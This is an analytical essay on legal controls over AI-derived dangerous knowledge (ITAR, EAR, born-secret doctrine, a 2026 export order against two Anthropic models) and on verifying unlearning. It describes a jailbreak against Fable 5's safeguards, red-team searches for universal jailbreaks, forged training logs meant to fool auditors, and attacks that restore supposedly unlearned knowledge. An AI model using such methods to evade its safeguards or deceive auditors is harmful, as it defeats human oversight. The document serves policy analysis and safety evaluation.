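In the United States, two sets of regulations cover most exports of sensitive information. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items.

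### Information needed for a listed item

ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". The definition, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, has four parts:

- information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a military item, in forms such as blueprints, photographs and instructions
- classified information about military items and services
- information under an invention secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention
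- software directly related to military items

Most technical data qualifies because of what people need it for. Classified information and secret inventions qualify because an official has already restricted them. Wording doesn't matter, so if a missile manual is technical data in English, its French translation is too.

The EAR uses the term "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon agency DTSA, defines this as information necessary for purposes including the development, production, use or repair of an item. It can take "any tangible or intangible form", including speech, drawings and formulae, so an engineer can export technology by reading out a formula over the phone.

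A proposition-centred rule needs a list of dangerous facts, which would itself be dangerous to publish. Export law avoids this problem by listing items instead. The Commerce Department can publish a list of lasers and machine tools, and the control also covers whatever a person needs to know to build them. A bank that did the same would list its vault and never have to write the combination, 7481, in the rule. The drawback is that someone has to work out whether a piece of information is necessary for a listed item, which can take an expert hours.

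"Necessary" also has a narrow meaning here. According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, which reproduces a passage of the EAR, the control covers technology that is "required" for a listed item. The regulations define "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required", so A, B and C are not controlled, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

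This definition handles the problem of harmless parts neatly. Applied to the vault, it would probably control the handbook's hint and leave the founding year alone. But it works only if somebody can identify the part that makes the difference, so it gives little guidance when a plan needs ten ordinary facts and none is special. It also leaves out a lot of the help that AI developers worry about. An explanation that saves a weapons team a month of work may greatly increase the team's capability without being "peculiarly responsible" for anything.

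### Published information and foreign readers

Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a late 2025 article in Just Security, compares the two exemptions. Under the EAR, information is "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and a public website is enough. ITAR's "public domain" depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of the kind researchers ordinarily publish. A fact on an obscure website could therefore be exempt under the EAR but not under ITAR.

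The exemptions make control depend on a fact's history. Once someone lawfully puts a controlled formula on a website, the formula no longer needs an EAR licence. The reasoning resembles measuring harm against a baseline, since restricting what everyone can already read achieves little. However, a baseline can reflect how hard something is to find or understand, whereas "published" is a yes-or-no test. The exemption also does not address Bostrom's attention hazards, in which someone picks out the dangerous item from a large body of public information.

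Whether export law restricts sharing information also depends on who receives it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. In Just Security's examples, giving some information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and giving it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the rule may force organizations that test AI models for biological risks to choose between using only US citizens, which makes the tests worse, and risking serious penalties.

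The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation treats information similarly, partly because both systems draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. It controls technology "required" for listed items and exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. But the EU rules generally concern where information goes and have no general equivalent of the deemed export. Emailing a controlled file from Munich to Beijing is an export, but a Chinese engineer reading it in Munich normally isn't. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that how multilateral standards apply to AI algorithms, training data and models is open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

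### Classification and the sum of harmless parts

Most official secrets are unclassified until an official decides to classify them. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, allows this only if the government owns, produces or controls the information, the information falls into a listed category such as military plans or intelligence methods, and its disclosure is reasonably likely to damage national security. A later president can amend or replace the order.

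Officials write classification guides instead of deciding afresh for every document. A guide lists the elements of information about a subject that need protection, with a level of secrecy and a duration for each. This is about as close as any government comes in practice to a proposition-centred definition. Many guides are themselves secret or restricted. Under the order, a person who paraphrases or restates classified information, or puts it into a new form, has to mark the result as classified too.

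The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't and that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. Under such a rule, the bank could leave the handbook and the brochure unmarked and keep secret only a document that combines the hint and the year.

Deep unlearning handles the same situation by removing one of the parts. The compilation rule sacrifices less, because everyone can keep using the parts, but it assumes that combining them takes some effort and produces a document an official can mark. A language model can combine the same parts within a conversation, and can do so for thousands of users before any official sees the result. The ownership condition is another obstacle, because if a private company's model derives a sensitive conclusion from public web pages, the government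 doesn't obviously own or control that conclusion, and an official may have no power to classify it.

### Born secret

The law on nuclear weapons has no such gap. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, explains that Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it, so even an undergraduate working alone can create it.

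In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees and from other open sources. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, the government sued to stop it. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case went on.

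In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the government can punish someone for publishing a conclusion drawn from public facts. The injunction shows that one judge was willing to treat such a conclusion as a secret, but it is weak support for a general rule.

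Zhang and Henderson nevertheless think there is "a high chance" that a developer would be liable if its model gave out nuclear weapons information, even if the model had synthesized it from public sources. That seems overconfident. The 1979 ruling doesn't bind other courts, as they acknowledge, and the criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to do so.

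On this last point, however, they make a worrying argument. Once the government had shown in 1979 that the magazine's article could cause injury, the judge more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it could. AI companies have gone further than the magazine by warning publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear risks. A prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence of what the companies believed, so testing models and reporting the results could count against them.

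Their account also separates a model's weights from its answers. They suggest that if a published model's weights contain nuclear secrets that anyone can retrieve, the weights themselves may be born secret, or at least the part that encodes the secrets. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. This approach would be proposition-centred for published models and output-centred for the rest, so two identical sets of weights could have different legal status depending on who holds them. The distinction is sensible policy because nobody can recall published weights, but it requires finding the part of a network that encodes a fact, which nobody can do cleanly.

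### Can a model's answer be controlled information?

Export law raises the same question for a far wider range of subjects, including aerospace, advanced manufacturing and chip-making. Just Security's article argues that existing law already covers a model's answers. It reasons that a missile schematic is technical data because of what someone needs it for, and that export law's definitions don't depend on whether an engineer or a computer produced it. By this reasoning, if a model gives a foreign user such a schematic, somebody has exported it.

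The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. They asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without tricks, about several categories of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The institute didn't say which categories, to avoid showing people where to look. It also didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right. A wrong schematic presumably isn't "required" for building a missile, so the test shows that models produce text of the controlled kind, but not how much of it the law would cover.

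The article gives three reasons not to exempt models' answers as published information, even though models learn mostly from public text. A model can combine scattered facts, or go beyond them, and so produce information that no source contains. Some public text may also fail to meet ITAR's stricter standard. And giving an answer to one user isn't the same as publishing it.

The reply about combination is the important one. It is essentially the government's argument from 1979, but export law supports it better, because the exemption covers public information and has no provision for information that someone could derive from it. The reply about private answers matters only when the content is new. A private answer may not count as publication, but if it only repeats a public web page, the information is already exempt.

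According to Just Security's article, the exporter is most likely the company that developed the model and gave the foreign user access, at least when one company does both. The user can't be the exporter because the user receives the information. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove fault, and the developer wouldn't automatically be excused even if the user jailbroke the model.

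A developer who accepted this would have trouble complying, because classifying an answer correctly depends on the technical threshold for the item, whether the information is already public, and the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking everything that might qualify would make the model useless for large parts of engineering. If American companies did so and Chinese companies didn't, foreign users could switch to Chinese models. The article recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and take account of what foreign models can already produce.

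The problem is easier to manage inside a company. Staff often use models before the safeguards are in place, and many employees are foreign nationals, so an answer shown to one of them could be a deemed export. Universities and defence firms already handle this with technology control plans, which include staff screening, training, access controls and audits. An AI company could also log what its employees ask.

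### The June 2026 order

When the US government first used export controls to limit access to AI models, it restricted whole models rather than trying to classify individual answers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

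The order was an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

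The immediate cause of the order was the Amazon researchers' method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides described the method very differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, so on his account the order was a reluctant last resort.

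Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every developer from releasing new ones. It still supported letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute set out a transparent and fair process.

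Anthropic's case about this method looks fairly strong, since it later tested weaker models and found a capability gain close to zero. But Commerce may still have been right to worry about the model. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which was much better at hacking than its rivals. An official who saw one small hole in those safeguards might reasonably have wondered whether there were larger ones.

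On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reports that the partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new classifier to block Amazon's method.

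Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the letter withdrawing the controls refers to Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how the company releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

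### Weights, model, access or answers

Lawyers disagreed about what the order controlled. Rozenshtein considered whether it covered the weights, dangerous answers or any access to the running model. Mayer Brown added the possibility that Commerce was treating the model itself as controlled technology.

| What Commerce might be controlling | What this would stop | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Sending the model's files abroad; letting foreign staff handle them | Fits export law best, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
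| The model itself | Any transfer of the model | Commerce never named a listed item that the model is necessary to develop, produce or use |
| Access | All use by foreign persons, whatever they ask | Commerce said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export |
| Answers | Giving foreign users information for cyberattacks, for example | Arguably fits the definition of "technology", but can't by itself justify blocking harmless answers |

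The definition of "technology" lists "models" alongside blueprints and diagrams. As Mayer Brown points out, the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters are very unlikely to have meant language models.

In practice, the ban controlled access to the model. It fits none of the four definitions of harmful knowledge, because it didn't single out a request, an answer, a training document or a fact. A nurse in Toronto who wanted help with a birthday poem lost access, as did everyone who wanted to attack a power grid. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The dispute would then depend on how well the filters worked, which is more a technical question than a legal one.

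Congress may also have thought that Commerce lacked the power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have had little purpose if the law already covered such use.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, criticized the order on different grounds. Signing up for the model took little more than an email address, and the order didn't stop an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. The ordinary export rules would forbid forwarding the answer if it were itself controlled technology, but the order covers only access to the model and doesn't specify which answers are controlled.

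The earlier attempt to control AI models, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had a much clearer target. It put on the control list the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company could tell from its own records whether it needed a licence. The threshold was a proxy for danger and took no account of what a model had learned, so it would have covered a huge model trained only on poetry but not a small one trained on weapons research. The Trump administration never put the rule into effect. Rozenshtein describes it as rescinded, and Mayer Brown as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

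A court might have settled which of these things Commerce can control. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the June order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond what the export-control statutes allow. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once access was restored, so the court did not rule.

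Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could clarify its position by using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know the limits in advance, whereas the June letter told one company that it had exceeded them without defining them for anyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that countries without leading AI developers should treat access to the best models as something a foreign government can withdraw within days.

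### New mathematics

By December 2026 the government was trying to restrict the cryptographic weaknesses that models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found, which were even harder to define. Nobody had published or classified these findings, and they didn't come from any government laboratory.

Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July, according to its account, it published two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings were also mathematical results about how to break a code, but they concerned methods that people rely on, so publishing them was likely to have a different effect. A rule that forbade cryptographic attacks as a topic would have treated both sets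 of findings the same way.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had made the discoveries separately, reported them promptly to the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They wouldn't publish even the exact dates. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

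The statement didn't mention any pause in research, but other reports did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that at least three companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. VandeHei writes that it was unclear whether all of them agreed to. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites anonymous Reuters sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the research, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

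The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Existing law fits these findings badly. They aren't about nuclear weapons, so they weren't automatically secret from the start. The 2009 order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, but private companies made these discoveries. Export controls cover technology for code-breaking equipment but exempt published information, so a company could apparently end the control by publishing, which the NSA wants to prevent. So far the restrictions seem to have depended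 largely on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

A binding rule would probably have to work somewhat like the Atomic Energy Act and apply to results no matter who found them. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from outside the United States already feared that the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to read it. Someone who learns how to break a cipher may need only a computer to use that knowledge, though possibly a very large one, whereas building a bomb also takes uranium or plutonium. That makes knowledge of how to break a cipher more dangerous to release, but also easier for others to find, since a rival laboratory needs only mathematicians, models and computing power.

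Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run. The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed. The pause may buy time to replace the weak methods, but one of Reuters' sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates.

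## What can be verified

When a company says it has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model's reach, a customer or regulator may want to check that claim. The definition of harm determines what they would check and how much help they would need from the company.

| Definition | Claim | Who can check it, and with what | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-centred | The system blocks forbidden requests | Anyone with an account and a labelled sample of requests | Misses are probably rare among similar requests |
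| Output-centred | The system gives no forbidden answers | The same, plus someone qualified to judge the answers | Harmful answers that the judges can recognize are probably rare for similar requests |
| Data-centred | Named documents have no influence on the model | An auditor with the training records and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training | The developer probably followed the stated procedure |
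| Proposition-centred | The model doesn't hold certain facts | A tester with the weights and a list of the facts | The methods tried didn't find the facts |

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 forbidden requests at random and a classifier blocks all of them. If the classifier's true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. It falls to 5% when

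p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 misses in a million similar requests. Showing that the rate is ten times lower would take about ten times as many clean tests.

If the 3,000 requests are all rewordings of a few questions, the tests aren't independent and the limit is too optimistic. The result also isn't evidence about requests unlike those tested. Pan and Wang's guardrail classifier, for example, passed in English but mostly failed when requests were translated. Attackers also look for the kind of request that gets through rather than choosing at random.

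The same arithmetic works for answers, but somebody has to judge each one. If the judges miss one harmful answer in five at random, finding none in 3,000 tests implies that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.125%. More tests won't reveal a kind of harm that the judges consistently miss. Under an effect rule, the result also becomes outdated as the baseline changes.

### The government's test of Fable 5

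Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards by the time the department lifted its controls on the model on 30 June 2026. Anthropic says they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is a general judgement without an error rate, and it covers the original safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already got past.

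Anthropic's figure of over 99% is the share of cases in which the revised classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The company doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, so readers can't calculate a confidence limit for it. Even a 1% miss rate could matter if an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Anthropic adds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and weaker models could do what the technique had got Fable 5 to do. The comparison with weaker models, rather than the 99% figure, suggests that the practical risk from this technique is small.

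According to Claims Journal (2026), outside testers also spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, without finding one. Skilled testers can adapt to a safeguard, so they may find weaknesses that a random sample would miss. But this search doesn't give an error rate, and a better team might have succeeded. The government learned of Amazon's narrower method within three days of the launch. Anthropic has since promised government partners earlier access to some of its most capable models and their safeguards, so they can test both before release.

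### The same weights from different documents

An auditor could check a data-centred rule by searching the training data for the forbidden documents, but only if the developer hands over the data it actually used. Checking a claim that a model has unlearned a document is even harder.

The auditor might compare the altered weights with those of a model retrained without the document. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), the researchers argue that this can't settle the question, because the same weights could arise with or without the document. Applied to the bank's memo, the argument goes like this:

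1. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change.
2. Different batches can give almost the same average. If σ² measures how much the changes vary between examples and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's average is at least a distance t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²). Larger batches therefore tend to have more similar averages.
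3. For each batch that contains the memo, there may be another batch that doesn't contain it but changes the weights in nearly the same way.
4. A training history without the memo could then lead to the weights the model already has. If unlearning means having weights that training without the memo could produce, the developer has unlearned the memo by doing nothing.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. In an experiment with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they found substitute batches that reproduced a training step, with a distance of no more than about a millionth between the resulting weights.

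They conclude that an auditor can check only one claim about unlearning, that the developer followed a particular procedure. This fits the (ε, δ) definition, which also compares procedures. An auditor can still find evidence against a developer. If the model recites the memo word for word, it almost certainly learned from the memo or a copy. But if it doesn't recite the memo, an auditor can't prove from its weights that it never learned from the memo.

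### Records that would count as evidence

The obvious evidence that a company followed a procedure is its training log, which records the weights at intervals, the batch used at each step and the settings. An auditor can repeat some of the steps and check that the results match. Thudi and colleagues argue that a log isn't enough, because a dishonest company can take the genuine log and alter only the steps that involved the memo.

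Later research suggests that altered logs are easier to detect than this implies. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different results because of rounding, so an auditor has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who tolerates only ordinary hardware errors should therefore catch such forgeries.

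*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves under certain assumptions that very few examples could substitute for a deleted one. The volume of suitable examples shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the error allowed, d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. When d − r is 10, making ε 100 times smaller makes that volume 10 billion times smaller. A forger would therefore probably need strange-looking data, which statistical tests could detect. This protection is weaker when the training data contain several near-copies of a document, since a near-copy could be a good substitute and look normal.

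Logs are more convincing if the developer commits to them before it has a reason to change them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe protocols in which the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. A model also tends to fit examples unusually well just after training on them, so an auditor can use saved weights to check whether it was trained on a logged batch. These checks caught every attack known from earlier research on training logs.

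*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the developer first give the auditor only hashes of the log, short digital fingerprints that would change if the log did. The auditor can later check the full log on a computing cluster that both sides trust, without seeing the raw data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation ran as described without revealing its inputs.

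For the vault model, good evidence would therefore include dated hashes of the dataset and code, a seed chosen in advance, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An auditor could search the dataset for the memo and rerun a random selection of training steps. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifying the computation shows only which data went in, so somebody may also need to control where the data come from.

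### Statistical tests of deletion

Auditors without such records can use a membership inference test, which estimates whether a document was in the training data, often from how well the model predicts its text. Developers often take a score near 0.5, the result expected from guessing, as a sign that a model has forgotten the deleted documents. A score near 0 or 1 means the test can distinguish the deleted documents from documents the model never trained on.

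Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found that the score can be misleading even when the deletion is perfect. They further trained copies of two small models on a set of documents, leaving out the ones to forget. For scientific abstracts, these copies scored about 0.47, close to chance, as they should. For books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, as if the deletion had failed, apparently because the comparison books came from a different population. With comparison books from the same source, the 0.26 became 0.52. An auditor therefore has to try the test on a properly retrained model first, which requires some of the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

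A score near 0.5 can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of one unlearning method on the abstracts, and four gave average scores near chance. In all four, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on documents it was not meant to unlearn. No setting they tried for three approximate methods passed all their checks, but exact retraining did.

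An unlearning guarantee is easier to disprove than to prove. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train a model repeatedly, each time including a random selection of batches and then unlearning them. An auditor tries to guess the selection from the unlearned model. If the guarantee's ε is small, the guesses should be little better than chance, so good guesses set a lower limit on ε.

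For methods with mathematical guarantees, the audit found very small lower limits on ε, consistent with their claims. For methods without guarantees, the limits were often above 50. An ε that large guarantees practically nothing, since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. However, a small limit shows only that this auditor guessed badly. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which would be impractical for a large language model.

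A developer could instead build evidence of deletion into the model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found that none of eleven existing methods combined forgetting, retained performance, privacy and auditability. It proposes adding a signal that an auditor with internal access can read but ordinary users can't. This would help an honest developer show that it had processed a deletion request, though a dishonest one could presumably add the signal without removing much.

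### Why silence doesn't show absence

A proposition-centred rule is harder to check because following a procedure doesn't guarantee that the fact is gone. If a tester asks for the vault code and doesn't get it, the model may lack the code, or it may have the code but refuse to give it, rank another answer higher or respond only to a different wording. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in models, which shows that a model can hold an answer even when 1,000 attempts fail to produce it.

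*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it, and finds that the first kind often works like the second. A model that had lost some facts should treat them like facts it had never seen. But in one experiment, the model's internal activity on forgotten material was very different from its activity on both retained and never-seen material, so it evidently still distinguished the forgotten facts. When the researchers mixed questions about forgotten facts with ordinary questions, the model also got worse at the ordinary ones. The survey concludes that forgotten material acts as a signal that makes the model behave as if it knew nothing.

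Other experiments recovered the facts themselves. Ren and colleagues cite several in which further training on different material brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge. The best evidence comes from training a model on some facts and testing it on independent ones. If the independent facts return, the new training didn't teach them, so the model probably still held those facts. Xiang and colleagues recovered many forgotten facts without any further training.

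Forgotten knowledge can also return when a developer compresses a model, often the last step before release. Compression commonly saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few levels. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite research from the 2025 ICLR conference that reported recovery of up to 83%. They found smaller effects in their own experiments, where compression raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in the worst cases.

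Sadhu and colleagues explain that common unlearning methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. These changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between rounding levels, so the rounding done in compression mostly undid them. Their method makes larger changes to about 3% of the weights, and compression then lowered accuracy by another 4 points. A tester should therefore check the compressed version that people will use, as well as the original.

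Recovering a fact from a model doesn't always prove that the model held it. Ren and colleagues warn that one kind of attack is powerful enough to make a model produce information it has never seen. Testers can guard against this by trying the same attack on a model that never learned the facts.

### Measuring resistance to relearning

Ren and colleagues also criticize the benchmarks for comparing unlearning methods. In TOFU and MUSE, another common benchmark, the model has only just learned the facts it must forget. Models tend to lose recent learning when they train on something else, so a method may seem to cause forgetting that would have happened anyway. Many tests also consider only the model's most likely answer, although the answer it was meant to forget may still have a high probability. The survey cites research in which unlearning a random 5% of the forget set worked about as well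 as unlearning all of it. This suggests that some methods suppress answers to a whole type of question, and that a good score doesn't show that the model has forgotten each fact.

A defender of unlearning can reply that researchers can measure these weaknesses. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), for example, estimates how much information about the forgotten data the original and altered models still share. This measure correlates strongly with how vulnerable the altered model is to attack.

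Researchers can also measure resistance to relearning directly. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) did this in *RepSelect*, noting that TOFU and MUSE don't test it. They divided material that models had already learned in pre-training into separate sets for unlearning, relearning and testing. After a simulated attacker had trained the model on the relearning set, they measured the probability of the correct answers to the test questions and counted the attacker's best result.

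Sondej and colleagues' method did better than five common ones in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. It reduced the probability of the target answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the five did. For one model's biology questions, the average probability per token was 0.017 after unlearning and rose only to 0.033 after relearning. The method was less effective on text about animal abuse, where it reduced the probability by about 13% per token. They calculate that this would still make a 50-token answer about 1,000 times less likely, but that overstates the protection because a model can often express the same content in many other ways.

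A test like this can replace "the model has forgotten" with a checkable claim, such as that a given amount of training on given material doesn't restore the facts. That claim doesn't cover an attacker with more time or better material. The biology attack, for example, used only 282 training texts. A good comparison would be a model that never learned the facts. If the altered model needs as much training as that model to learn them, it probably has little left to recover.

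### Is the easiest check always furthest from the harm?

For dangerous science, the definitions that are easiest to check are mostly not the ones closest to the harm. Anyone can count how many requests a classifier blocks, but the harm comes from what people do with the answers. Testing a rule based on effects requires expert judgement. Testing whether a model holds the facts requires access to the model's weights and a list of those facts, which may be secret.

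Privacy can be an exception. If a patient objects to a company training a model on their medical record, using the record is itself the harm. A company with reliable logs can show that it never trained on the record, so a rule against using it is fairly easy to check and close to the harm. Some secrets are another partial exception. A long encryption key is useful only if every character is right, so simply searching the model's answers for the key checks for something very close to the harm, although it would miss an encoded key.

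A definition can also be both hard to check and only loosely tied to the harm. It is difficult to prove that one paper on a pathogen no longer has any influence on a trained model, and the proof would do little to rule out harm if ten other papers contained the same facts.

The proposition-centred definition, which concerns the facts a model holds, is the hardest to check and not always the closest to the harm. A dangerous fact in a private model does no harm if the model never reveals it or acts on it, so the developer can reasonably concentrate on the model's answers. Once the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model without the developer's filters, so whether it still holds the fact matters a great deal.
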